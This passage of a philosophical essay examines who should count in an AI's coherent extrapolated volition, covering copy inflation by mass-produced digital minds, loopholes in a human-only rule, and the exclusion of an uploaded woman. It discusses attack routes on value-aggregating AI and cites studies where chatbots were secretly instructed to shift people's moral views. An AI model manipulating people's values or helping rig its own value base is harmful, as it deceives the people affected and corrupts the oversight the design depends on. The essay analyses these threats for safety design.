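
### Laws that exclude AI

Several American states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI and other nonhuman things, though mostly for reasons unrelated to copying. Idaho's 2022 statute denies personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded nearly the same list from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to recognize AI, bodies of water, land, plants, weather or astronomical objects as legal persons.

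None of these three texts mentions copying. The lists suggest that legislators were at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of rivers and lakes, which some environmental campaigners want courts to recognize as persons. That worry has little to do with being outvoted by copies.

James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative in Kentucky, is introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot serve as a shield from criminal liability. Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, also reports that the bill is meant to stop people from escaping responsibility for a crime because they used AI to carry it out. That concern would apply just as much if there were only one AI.

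In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier describes how companies call a chatbot's output protected speech when someone tries to regulate it, but disown the same output when it causes harm. Air Canada, for example, told a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that its customer-service chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Schneier thinks that words no person chose are a product, and that the company that built the model should answer for them.

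One of Schneier's points resembles the argument about copying, though he does not discuss copied minds. American free-speech law is based on the assumptions that speech takes effort and that listeners have attention to spare. A system that can produce millions of individually tailored political messages an hour undermines both. As with mass-produced voters, a rule that worked while something was scarce may fail once machines can produce it in large quantities.

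The arguments in Delaware come closest to the worry that non-human members could outnumber humans. The ACLU of Delaware warns that votes from the state's more than 2 million registered business entities, roughly twice its human population, could drown out those of residents. The amendment's sponsor, Kerri Evelyn Harris, gives a different reason, which is that governments get their legitimacy from the consent of human beings (quoted in Delaware House Democrats, *House Passes Legislation to Strengthen the Democratic Process in the First State*, 2026).

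Delaware could also combine company voting with AI personhood. Hoel and Aguirre say the state is exploring AI-run companies. If legislators approved them and one bought a share in a Fenwick Island cottage, the town's current charter would seem to let it register to vote, although a human might still have to cast the ballot. Karsnitz called the idea of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, controlling a small town "the stuff of science fiction". House Bill 430 does not mention AI, but it would rule out voting by such a company.

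People who disagree about consciousness or liability can still agree to limit membership to humans, because there are several different reasons to do so. But the agreement could be fragile. A state that excluded AI to keep criminals from using it to escape responsibility might drop the exclusion once it had another way to hold those criminals responsible, even if copying was still a danger.

### If nobody can fix it later

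The elections differ in what a manipulator needed for each additional vote.

| System | What one more vote required |
|---|---|
| Scottish counties after 1832 | A paper share of a property and a man willing to hold it |
| Newark, 2018 | A company that owned property |
| Fenwick Island | A company with a share of a property and a person with an unused ballot |
| Idena | A person willing to solve puzzles for a few minutes |
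| CEV with a sentience test | A digital mind that passes |

Newark was the easiest to exploit, because one lawyer could cast all 31 votes. Elsewhere each vote required another human, and Hope's two-month search suggests how much that can slow a manipulator. A sentience test would bring back Newark's problem on a far larger scale, because a maker could create minds that both qualify for votes and cast them.

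That supports the human-only rule over a sentience test, but it is weaker evidence that the rule would hold against a determined attack. None of these manipulators could have manufactured a human, and they had easier methods. The prizes were also small: a seat in Parliament, a seat on a town council, or a $27.6 million loan. Control of CEV would be worth far more, so people might attempt things these manipulators would not have considered.

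The repairs are even harder to apply to an extrapolation base. Newark changed its charter thirteen months after the referendum, and Parliament took more than fifty years to restrict the paper votes that followed the 1832 reform. In both places, people noticed the problem because they could see who had voted, and the bodies that made the rules could still change them. If someone manipulated an extrapolation base, there might be no chance to correct it, so builders would have to find the gaps in a human-only rule before using it, including gaps as small as the one Newark's council put off closing.

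## Where the human-only rule can be evaded

Dr. Evil's plan depends on the assumption that "surely uploads count as human". The assumption is easy to make because people use "human" for an animal of the species *Homo sapiens*, for anyone with a human past, and for any mind that thinks and feels as people do. An upload of a woman has her past and her way of thinking but no living body. If builders wrote only "all humans" into the rule, an AI could reasonably read it as admitting all trillion copies. The rule keeps copies out only if "human" means a living biological human, and some biological cases are also hard to classify.

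### Bodies, brains and births

Legislators have already written a definition of this kind. The U.S. Congress' *Born-Alive Infants Protection Act of 2002* defines "person" and "human being" in federal law to include any baby of the species *Homo sapiens* that is born alive. The baby must have completely left its mother and then breathe, have a heartbeat or a pulsing umbilical cord, or move its voluntary muscles. A midwife can check these signs in a minute. But the definition includes these babies without excluding anyone else, and it relies on people already knowing which beings belong to the species.

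A human clone would pass this test, and it should, because clones are like identical twins born years apart. Someone trying to evade the rule could clone himself, but each clone would need nine months in a womb and would be born with his genes but none of his memories or opinions.

A child who grew from an edited embryo would also qualify under the human-only rule. *Human Enhancements and Voting* (Blodgett-Ford, 2021) distinguishes enhanced people whom others still see as human from people so altered that others would doubt it. No set number of edits marks the boundary. This hardly matters for manipulation, since an edited child takes as long to produce as any other and nobody knows how to edit a political conviction into an embryo.

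One participant in the online discussion of Dai's story wanted a stricter rule that excluded anyone conceived by in vitro fertilization. That would exclude millions of people and would not prevent any copying. Doubts about who is fully human have also been used to deny people the vote. Blodgett-Ford recalls the Dred Scott decision of 1857, in which the US Supreme Court denied citizenship to Black Americans whose ancestors had been enslaved, calling them a "subordinate and inferior class of beings". A rule that allowed for degrees of humanity would let whoever applied it exclude opponents.

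The definition also has to specify when membership begins. If embryos counted, a manipulator could make them in bulk and freeze them, without waiting nine months or finding anyone to carry them. The supply of eggs might not limit this for long. *The astonishing embryo models of Jacob Hanna* (2025) describes how Hanna, a biologist, gets stem cells to assemble themselves into something like an embryo. His mouse versions had beating hearts in 2022, and human versions could soon be difficult to tell from real embryos. Starting membership at birth avoids this problem.

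The meaning of birth becomes unclear if there is no mother. A child who spent all of gestation in a machine would not qualify under the literal wording of the 2002 Act. No such machine exists yet. El Español's *La incubadora líquida que reproduce las funciones del útero materno* (2026) reports that Fetalife, a Catalan company, is preparing its first human trial after supporting animal fetuses for 21 days, but its device is meant for babies born at 22 to 26 weeks. An Australian team is testing an artificial placenta in sheep and hopes to give premature babies another three or four weeks of development. The team's leader thinks clinical use is at least 10 to 15 years away, according to Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026).

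An artificial womb that could replace pregnancy entirely would weaken the human-only rule more than cloning or gene editing would. Figures in the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* imply about 134 million births a year worldwide. To gain 1 percent of the weight through newborns, a manipulator would need 81 million of them, about 60 percent of a year's births, and for now a woman has to carry each one. With artificial wombs, the number of babies would be limited by machines and money instead. The manipulator would still have to wait nine months and could not choose what the babies would come to want.

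Laboratories can also grow small clusters of human brain cells, called brain organoids. They are alive and genetically human, so a rule that required only living human cells would include them. Requiring a body would exclude them, but a body alone is not enough. MIT Technology Review's *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine* (2025) discusses "bodyoids", bodies grown from stem cells that could never be conscious and could supply organs for transplant. Futurism's *Meat Space* describes reports that the founders of the startup R3 Bio hope to grow brainless clones into which aging or sick people could move their brains.

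A brainless human body has no wishes for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to extrapolate, but someone could grow brainless newborns and link each one to a computer running a purpose-built mind. Each would then have a heartbeat, human DNA and opinions that its maker chose. Suppose each costs $20,000, the price used earlier for raising a child in a poor country, and has a 99 percent chance of agreeing with the maker. A net supporter would then cost about $20,400, which is less than half the $50,000 calculated for children but still about a million times the price of a compressed digital copy. CEV's builders could close this loophole by requiring that a living human brain do the thinking.

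| Candidate | Living human cells | Living human body | Born, and thinks with a living human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, or child from an edited embryo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen embryo | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Brain organoid | Yes | No | No |
| Brainless body run by a computer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person with an implant that steadies a tremor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Upload | No | No | No |

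More ambitious implants would cause problems even for the last column. Suppose an implant did half of someone's thinking, and a later model did nine-tenths. There is no obvious place to stop between the two, so the line between human and non-human would become a matter of degree, like Schelling's "some gas". Blodgett-Ford also imagines a consciousness that arises from parts in different places, perhaps in several human bodies. If one mind ran through implants in a thousand people, counting living brains would give it the weight of a thousand members. The easiest protection is to fix the list before anyone can build such implants.

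### Choosing the typical mind

Some builders might define "human" by the mind instead of the body. A reader of Dai's story suggested that CEV should extrapolate all the humans who *could* exist, not only those who do. Copying would then be pointless, because every possible version of Dr. Evil and of everyone else would already be included.

Dai answered that this would require a definition that distinguishes human minds from all other possible minds. Designers might describe a typical human mind as a prototype and count any mind within a certain distance of it. But the result would then depend on the prototype. A designer who chose a devout prototype would find that humanity, on reflection, is devout. Dai concluded that designers who are free to pick any prototype might as well have the AI extrapolate only their own wishes.

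Copying a mind many times moves the average of everyone alive toward that mind. If ordinary people are at 0 on a line and Dr. Evil and his copies are at 1, the average for *N* ordinary people and *n* copies is *n* / (*N* + *n*), which is also the copies' share of the weight when all minds are weighted equally. For 8 billion people and a trillion copies, the average is 0.992. If "human" means any mind within 0.5 of the average, the copies are human and ordinary people are not. Ordinary people then get no weight, whereas equal weights would have left them 0.8 percent.

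The median is harder to shift, since it stays at 0 until the copies outnumber everyone else, but that takes only 8 billion copies, and then the median jumps to 1. Builders could calculate the prototype before anyone makes copies, but they would still have to choose a maximum distance from it, and a short one would exclude people with unusual minds. Checking for a living human brain doesn't require choosing a prototype or a distance.

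### How slowly families shift the weight

If newborn humans can join, a group can gain weight by having more children. When a group doubles every *D* years, the time it takes to grow from size *a* to size *b* is

*t* = *D* × log₂(*b* / *a*)

The Amish, a Christian group who avoid much modern technology, are among the fastest-growing populations in North America. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts their number at 421,200 and reports that it doubles about every 20 years. Families average five or more children, and at least 85 percent of the children join the church as young adults. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) puts the number of people alive in July 2026 at 8.30 billion, so about one person in 19,700 is Amish.

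The UN expects world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The Amish would reach one percent of that, or 103 million, after 7.9 doublings, which would take about 160 years if they doubled every 20 years. It may take them more than 220 years, because they grew by only 2.5 percent in the past year, or about 10,245 people, which implies a doubling time of 28 years. A group of digital minds that started at the same size and doubled every night would need eight nights.

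Governments can try to speed this up. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) mentions Israel's long-standing fertility policy, which aims partly to maintain a Jewish majority, and the forced sterilization of minorities in many countries. But if a country with 1 percent of the world's people and births doubled its birth rate for 20 years, it would gain about 27 million extra people, and its share of the world's population would rise to only about 1.3 percent. The policy would also have to outlast several governments.

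### Which year's population?

A closed list would stop even this slow drift, but someone has to choose its date. Another participant in the discussion of Dai's story pointed out that using the population of 2000 to shut out later copies would reward whichever groups grew fastest between 1900 and 2000. Using the population of 1900 would reward the groups that grew fastest before then, and so on. The participant asked why Dr. Evil's increase is any less legitimate than those earlier ones.

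The choice would make a large difference. These shares of world population come from the UN Population Division's *The World at Six Billion* (1999), and the 2050 figures are its projections.

| Date of the list | Africa | Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 13.4% | 63.5% | 20.6% |
| 1900 | 8.1% | 57.4% | 24.7% |
| 1999 | 12.8% | 60.8% | 12.2% |
| 2050 (projected) | 19.8% | 59.1% | 7.0% |

Moving the date from 1999 back to 1900 would double Europe's weight and cut Africa's by more than a third. Nearly everyone alive in 1900 is dead, so in practice an early date would give extra weight to living members of groups that used to make up a larger share of the population.

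Some changes in the population also resulted from crimes. Baum points out that Indigenous peoples would be far more numerous without the genocides committed against them, and that they tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than other groups do. An AI that counts whoever is alive today therefore gives those values less influence, which Baum compares to "might makes right". Counting the people alive at an earlier date would still leave out those who were never born.

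No date is fair to everyone, but builders worried about copying need only a date that nobody could have prepared for. World population grows by about 0.83 percent a year, so moving the date by a year barely changes any large group's weight, but moving it by a week could determine whether Dr. Evil's copies count. Builders could therefore announce a date a year in the past. They could also make an exception for the about 134 million babies born since then, because nobody can have copied them.

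### Attacks that leave the list alone

Baum tries to find every way of manipulating an AI that follows a society's combined values. He uses the three choices from his earlier paper (standing, measurement and aggregation) and distinguishes manipulating a system's design from manipulating the world in which the system runs.

| | In the design | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
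| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None |

A human-only rule blocks one further attack on standing, the mass production of new members, which Baum says could be as simple as copying software onto new hardware. All the attacks in the table would still be possible, and outsiders could also hack the system or pressure its designers.

A group can increase its share of the total weight by killing people outside the group. Baum imagines a world with two countries, one of which invests in AI and the other in weapons. The first builds an AI that serves all living humans. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the AI serves the survivors. In a world with many countries, killing everyone in one of them would gain the killers little. A bloc of 1 billion people in a world of 8.3 billion has 12.0 percent of the weight, and killing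 a rival bloc of the same size would raise that to 13.7 percent.

Leaders might still try killing rivals, particularly if the rivals' wishes were likely to block something the leaders badly wanted. They could also misjudge the consequences. Baum notes that governments had been considering nuclear war for decades before scientists discovered nuclear winter, which would harm the attacker too. Leaders would gain less from killing if builders kept murdered members on the list and extrapolated their wishes from surviving records, though thin records would make the results unreliable.

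Persuasion can change what members value without violence, and AI is becoming good at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. Compared with a neutral chat, elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points and AI raised it by 12.9.

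The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

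A lasting shift of 1.9 points could still be cheap for a manipulator. If each conversation cost 10 cents, reaching 8 billion people would cost $800 million. If average agreement started at 50, producing the same shift through new members would require raising more than 300 million children who all agreed completely, at a cost of over $6 trillion. Once a human-only rule prevents copying, persuasion looks like the cheapest remaining attack on a system that measures people's present opinions.

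CEV is better protected against manipulation, because extrapolation should remove opinions that rest on false claims. Baum concedes that efforts to change people's current values may not affect CEV, though other forms of manipulation might. A change in basic values would be harder to undo, because the AI extrapolates from people as they are now.

Evidence that a chatbot can cause such a change is thin. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds. When it argued for strictness, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then 7.0. But the chatbot argued for raising low ratings and lowering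 high ones, and extreme answers tend to drift in those directions anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) assigned 200 American adults either to talk through a dilemma with a neutral chatbot or only to read a fixed AI-written text about it. Compared with the readers, those who chatted shifted toward personal goals, but the difference had almost vanished by the next task.

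Forced assimilation, or schooling that a government controls from infancy, lasts much longer than a chat. Restricting membership to humans does nothing about either.

### Minds that change what members want

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could move people to act on their concern for others, by letting them give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21 pence, though neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later. Such concern matters for a human-only rule because members' wishes can include the welfare of beings who are not members. A maker can exploit that concern without persuading anyone, by creating more beings for members to care about.

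Suppose all 8 billion members care about total welfare, meaning the sum of how well every being's life goes. The AI must use the same resources for either Plan A, which improves each human life by 10 units, or Plan B, which improves each digital life by 1 unit. With a million digital minds, Plan A adds 80 billion units and Plan B adds 1 million, so every member prefers Plan A. If someone creates a trillion digital minds, Plan B adds 1 trillion units, and every member now prefers it, although the membership has not changed and no digital mind has any weight of its own in the AI's decision.

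If there are *N* humans, Plan A gives each of them *h* units, and Plan B gives each digital mind *d* units, the members switch when the number of digital minds exceeds

*N* × *h* / (*w* × *d*)

where *w* is how much members value a unit of digital welfare compared with a unit of human welfare. In the example *w* is 1, and the switch comes at 80 billion minds. If members value digital welfare at a hundredth of human welfare, it comes at 8 trillion, so a maker with cheap copies just makes more. A maker could also raise *d* by building minds that feel more intensely. Baum warns that an AI designed to increase happiness directly would be open to the same trick, so giving up on members' wishes would not prevent it.

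Many real members would care about more than totals. If 20 percent cared only about totals, a trillion new minds would probably not bring about Plan B, because the other 80 percent would still prefer Plan A. But the 20 percent might be able to stop Plan A, since blocking takes less agreement than acting.

How easily the rule can be evaded also depends on how members value copies. *Replication Ethics* (2017) asks whether emulating one person, Alice, *N* times is worth as much as emulating *N* different people. If each life has the value *V*, both are worth *NV*, and anyone who accepts this should prefer the copies if they are cheaper to run. Some people feel that repeating Alice's life is worth less than adding new lives, or that it adds nothing. If every further copy were worth half as much as the one before, a trillion Alices would be worth less than two different people. Members who valued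 copies this way would hardly be swayed by the number of exact copies, but they could still be swayed by a trillion purpose-built minds with different lives.

Baum's definition of manipulation includes a maker creating minds to sway the choice, even if those minds are happy. But the definition is deliberately broad and also includes teaching ethics and campaigning for women's suffrage, so calling something manipulation does not settle whether members should accept it.

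If the minds feel nothing, extrapolated members would know that, and the minds should no longer sway them. If the minds do feel, their suffering is a good reason to change plans, whatever their maker intended. A doctor would not refuse to treat a girl because her parents conceived her to secure an inheritance. CEV is meant to reflect choices that members make from their own values and true beliefs, including the choice of Plan B because a trillion beings really need help.

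The maker's aims become a problem when the maker builds minds whose welfare depends on achieving those aims. The church in the earlier example could build a trillion minds that suffer unless everyone lives under its law. Members who care about total welfare would then have a reason to adopt the law, even if none of them believed in it. This resembles taking hostages more than winning an argument, although the minds' suffering would be real.

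The members' response would be proper insofar as it helps the minds themselves. An AI might be able to remove whatever makes them suffer, or give them a world of their own where everyone follows the law. The minds would then be well and the church would gain nothing. If the church had ruled out such remedies, members who had thought longer might still refuse to give in, because doing so would encourage others to use the same tactic.

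Refusal deters only makers who expect it, so the AI's policy would have to be public before they started building. One reader of Dai's story proposed a harsher policy, in which the AI commits in advance to killing all the copies if anyone makes a trillion copies of himself. This might well deter Dr. Evil, but if it failed, the AI would kill the copies for something he did.

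## What the rule costs genuine digital persons

A human-only rule excludes the copies Dr. Evil made in an attempted fraud, but it also excludes digital people who have nothing to do with fraud. Imagine a retired teacher called Joan, whose body is failing. The only treatment left is to scan her brain, which destroys it, and run the result on a computer. The upload wakes up with Joan's memories, recognizes her husband and goes back to arguing with her sister about politics. She never copies herself. A year later, the builders of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) start the AI with a human-only rule. The AI leaves out Joan's wishes because she uploaded, though it would have extrapolated them along with everyone else's if her body had lasted one more year.

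Joan loses very little influence, since her weight would have been about one part in 8.3 billion. If the rule wrongs her, it does so by denying her a standing that her husband and sister have, or by leaving everyone like her dependent on the members' goodwill. She has made no copies of herself, so keeping her out prevents no copy inflation, and the rule excludes her because of what other people might do.

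Laws often burden harmless people for this kind of reason. A speed limit slows drivers who would be safe at 70 miles per hour, but that burden is small and every driver bears it. Joan and her sister both benefit from keeping Dr. Evil out, but only Joan and other digital persons bear the burden of the rule.

Bostrom and Shulman think that a brain emulation can count as survival for the person emulated, much like waking from a coma. If so, the rule includes a woman in a coma but excludes one who has survived as an emulation. This looks stranger because Yudkowsky, according to Arbital, would include cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains were frozen in the hope of later revival, as long as revival is possible. Like those patients, the emulated woman will live in the future the AI shapes. Her relatives might also take offense if the AI ignored her, which leaves only Yudkowsky's wish for a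 simple boundary as a reason to exclude her.

Some people would say that Joan died during the scan and that the upload is someone new. On that view, the upload never had a place to lose, but she still has wishes about the future and a husband who thinks she is his wife, so whether to count her is still an open question.

### The same mind on different hardware

In 2014, Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed the two-part principle of equal moral status that Shulman and Bostrom apply to digital minds. Under it, two minds with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of what they run on (*substrate non-discrimination*) or how they came into existence (*ontogeny non-discrimination*). If the emulation is accurate, Joan has the same moral status after the scan as before it.

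Bostrom and Shulman mention two possible exceptions, from the philosophers Mary Ann Warren and Shelly Kagan. Warren holds that relationships can affect moral status, so a pet or a baby may have a higher status than its abilities alone would give it. Kagan holds that a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the human could so easily have had typical ones. Both exceptions raise the status of beings with lesser abilities without lowering Joan's, and Warren thinks abilities like Joan's are enough by themselves.

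Shulman and Bostrom write that before defending a special privilege for humans, people should look hard at similar positions that were once widely supported and used to justify oppression. They ask whether discriminating between humans and digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Their answer depends on how similar the digital mind is to a human one. Some digital minds would differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, and treating such different beings differently need not be objectionable. But they say this defense does not cover minds very similar to human ones, such as brain emulations.

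The philosopher Peter Singer would object to the rule on wider grounds. *Science and Speciesism* quotes his definition of *speciesism* as a bias toward the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. The charge rests on the principle that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. Joan's interest in not being switched off is presumably comparable to her sister's interest in staying alive.

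Singer's criticism may be right about Joan, but his alternative would be hard to use safely as a membership rule. He wants each individual judged by its actual characteristics, such as whether it is aware of itself as existing over time. Joan would pass, but newborns and people with advanced dementia might not, and CEV is supposed to include them. Judging individuals separately would also bring back the examiners that the human-only rule was meant to make unnecessary.

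### Those affected should have a say

Political theorists call the question of who belongs to a self-governing group the *boundary problem*. Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, describes the two usual answers. The *all-affected principle* gives a say to everyone a decision relevantly affects, and the *all-subjected principle* gives one to everyone relevantly subject to it. Joan qualifies under both, since an AI that shapes everyone's future will affect her life and she will have to live under whatever it enforces. In Bowman's collection, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg conclude that neither principle excludes AIs as such. An AI would have to meet standards of agency and be capable of being harmed or benefited, and they are unsure that any AI ever will. An accurate upload of a retired teacher would meet these requirements much more easily.

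Robert Goodin, another contributor, explains how a boundary can stop making sense. He argues that countries had good reason to let people who lived near one another vote together, because neighbors used to affect each other far more than they affected strangers abroad. Nearness is a worse guide to how much people affect one another now that they affect others on the far side of the world. Similarly, having a human body has always been an excellent sign that someone is a person who can hold and argue for political views, but it would stop being one on the day Joan woke up.

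Goodin also gives a reason to distrust people who defend an existing boundary. Before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, the *Poor Man's Guardian* predicted that the men about to gain the vote would help others win it too, but most of them did not. Each new voter dilutes the votes of those who already have one, so members of any group have a selfish reason to find arguments against newcomers persuasive.

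The all-affected principle is too broad, however. If the church in the earlier example makes and runs a trillion digital people, the AI's decisions affect every one of them. The principle then gives them 99.2 percent of the weight for the same reason that it gives Joan her share. It gives builders no basis for treating a woman who uploaded to stay alive differently from minds that someone made to win.

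Moret's proposal has the same difficulty but goes further in trying to address it. *Sentientist CEV* would have the AI do what all present and future sentient beings, including animals and digital minds, would agree on after long reflection. Moret would admit any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. Moret's argument starts from two versions of CEV that nearly everyone would reject, one that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive of the lab that builds the AI and one that extrapolates only the wishes of men. Although men might, on reflection, care about women as much as about themselves, nobody would want to bet on it if they could include women directly. Moret thinks leaving out sentient non-humans is the same kind of bet with worse odds.

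Under the proposal, the AI would act at each moment only on the volitions of beings who already exist, and new beings would be included once they came into existence. Moret chose this arrangement because an AI that had to satisfy everyone who would exist after its action could create vast numbers of minds with trivial wishes and then satisfy those. Existing members would not agree to the creation of such minds, knowing that any new minds would share control.

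This protects the process from the AI, but less so from other people. Dr. Evil makes the copies before the AI starts, so they are members from the outset and no earlier member can refuse them. Moret does not claim that sentientist CEV is the best choice all things considered, and lists reasons against it, including political backlash and accidents in which an AI creates many digital minds but misjudges their suffering. Copy inflation by outsiders is another reason against it.

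### Loyalty to one's own species

The philosopher Bernard Williams denied that favoring humans is a prejudice like racism. In *The Human Prejudice*, he begins by rejecting the idea that humans matter to the universe, because he thinks the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter. He argues that human beings matter more *to us*, which he finds unsurprising. People who learn that a human being is trapped in a burning building send help without asking how intelligent or self-aware the person is.

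Critics reply that "it's a human being" is no better as a reason than "he's white". Williams answers that racists, when pressed, rarely gave race alone as their reason and instead made up false claims about intelligence or character. People who favor humans don't usually feel the need for a further claim. He also argues that the critics' own standard, self-awareness, is no better justified, because they cannot say why it should matter when being human does not, except that it matters to us.

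In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who objects that this difference is a historical accident, since a racist could appeal to race alone. Grau accepts that the difference is contingent but thinks it still shows how deep the concern for humanity goes. He claims only that being human can be one legitimate moral consideration among others, which leaves open when it counts and how much. On his view, a non-human could sometimes have a status equal to or higher than a human's.

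Williams himself limits the argument in a way that matters for Joan. With animals, he says, the only question is how humans should treat them, because animals cannot ask for a justification or offer one. A white man who thought the only question about women or people of color was how "we" should treat "them" would already be prejudiced. Williams then imagines intelligent aliens who live by rules they understand. Anyone who thought the only question was how to treat these visitors would, in his words, have "seriously underestimated the problem". Joan can ask why she has lost her place. A rule that leaves her treatment to the members' judgment treats her as Williams says people may treat animals.

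His essay ends with a scenario in which benevolent aliens conclude that the universe would be better off without humanity. He thinks the only question left then is "Which side are you on?" This is a good reply to a manufactured electorate that wants to replace human life with something else, but a poor one to Joan, who was on the human side all her life and has given no reason to think she has changed.

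Kagan's position supports Joan's case more than it supports the rule, though it is sometimes taken as another defense of favoring humans. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, an article on an Oxford ethics blog, reports a lecture in which Kagan used Superman as a test. Superman belongs to another species, and nobody thinks he matters less for it. Kagan concluded that most people are not speciesists but *personists*, who give a higher status to persons. Joan is as good a candidate for that status as Superman.

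Kagan extends the higher status to humans who never became persons but might have. In *On 'Modal Personism'* (2015), Jeff McMahan doubts that this works for everyone it is meant to cover. He distinguishes the claim that a person can survive a brain injury in a severely impaired state from the claim that an organism born without the genes for a typical human brain could have been a person. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer replies that giving extra weight to members of a species whose typical adults are persons is an old idea from natural law ethics, which philosophers have already criticized at length. The dispute shows an advantage of the human-only rule, which includes a severely disabled child without anyone having to settle what the child might have been. Builders could keep that advantage by admitting all humans and Joan.

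Another defense of the human-only rule appeals to special ties. Most governments spend far more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, and most people accept that a community may favor its members. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this argument would not exclude digital minds who have become part of the community, for instance as administrators, advisers or factory workers, since people may have closer ties to them than to strangers on another continent. Joan has even closer ties. The human-only rule also includes an uncontacted tribe with no ties to the people who build the AI, but excludes a builder's mother if she has uploaded.

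### Equal status without an equal vote

A better defense accepts that Joan has the same moral status as her sister but denies that she must therefore have the same weight. Bostrom and Shulman list several reasons for treating equals differently. A doctor with one dose of a life-saving drug might give it to a younger patient, who has more to gain from it. Parents owe more to their own children than to other people's. A promise creates a duty to one person and not to another of the same status. Practical considerations may also matter. For example, digital minds are easy to copy, so they may require special rules about how they reproduce.

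Only the last of these supports the human-only rule, and it fits Joan badly. A rule about reproduction would restrict what she does with her file, but the human-only rule takes away her weight even if she does nothing with it. The human-only rule also seems to fail Shulman and Bostrom's test of whether people would accept the same restriction on humans. Suppose a drug for a heart condition also let people duplicate themselves. Even if a country made the duplicates share a vote, it would seem harsh to disenfranchise a patient who took the drug for the heart condition and never duplicated themselves.

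Children and resident foreigners are the usual examples of people with full moral status and no vote. The comparison with children does not carry over to CEV, which includes them. Countries keep children from voting because their judgment is immature, and extrapolation is supposed to make up for that. Foreigners can usually vote somewhere else or become citizens, but Joan has nowhere else to vote if one AI serves the whole world.

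The remaining argument is practical. Builders may be unable to admit Joan without also admitting the copies. This argument is serious and can justify a rule that treats her unfairly, but it makes her exclusion a sacrifice for public safety, not something she deserves. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people may owe AIs compensation for restricting them for public safety, and could pay it once the danger has passed. Joan would have at least as good a claim to compensation.

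### Can the members speak for her?

Defenders of the rule can appeal to representation through concern. They can say that Joan doesn't need a place in the base because her husband, her sister and millions of other members care what happens to her.

In 1820 the philosopher James Mill made the same argument about women. He argued in his essay on government that anyone with power over others will use it for personal gain, and that unchecked rulers would reduce everyone else to something like slavery. People therefore need representatives who share their interests. But Mill thought that those whose interests were indisputably included in other people's "may be struck off without inconvenience" (reprinted in Liberty Fund's *James Mill on Women and Representative Government*). His examples were children, because their parents looked after their interests, and women, because he believed that fathers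 or husbands shared the interests of almost all of them.

Two Irish-born socialists, Anna Doyle Wheeler and William Thompson, replied in 1825 with *Appeal of One Half the Human Race, Women*. Only Thompson's name is on the title page, but in the book he calls himself the scribe of Wheeler's opinions and says that she wrote a few of the pages herself. *Feminist Political Theory without Apology* (2020) treats the book as their joint work.

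Thompson and Wheeler begin by arguing that Mill contradicts himself. His whole case for representation rests on the claim that people abuse unchecked power. If men can be trusted with power over women, that claim fails for half of humanity, or about three quarters once children are included. Mill cannot use the claim to argue for men's right to vote and then drop it when women ask for the same protection.

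They then divide women into groups to test whether men share their interests. Some women have neither a husband nor a father, so nobody's interests include theirs. Adult daughters and wives have a man who is supposed to represent them, but the law gives husbands great power over their wives, and Thompson compares marriage to domestic slavery. They also ask why, even if two people's interests were identical, either should lose political rights because of it.

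Like the woman with no father or husband, a purpose-built digital person may have no human relatives. Joan has a husband who loves her, but their interests can still conflict. He might want the AI to spend electricity on hospitals for aging bodies, while she wants it spent on the computers that keep her running. Thompson also argues that people sympathize less with those who resemble them less, and that the temptation to abuse someone grows as their ability to resist shrinks. Joan closely resembles the members. A digital person with no face and no human childhood would get less sympathy than she does and be more vulnerable to abuse.

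CEV differs from Mill's proposal in an important way, because it would consult people's extrapolated volitions and not the husbands of 1820 as they were. Thompson allowed that this could matter. He thought that rulers would need no restraints if they understood how far their interests coincided with everyone else's and were sympathetic enough by habit to act on that knowledge. Extrapolation would supply the knowledge, but it is much less clear that it would supply the sympathy, because a person can know exactly how much someone else is suffering and not care. Yudkowsky's extrapolation lets people hear every argument for caring about others, but it cannot guarantee that the arguments will persuade them.

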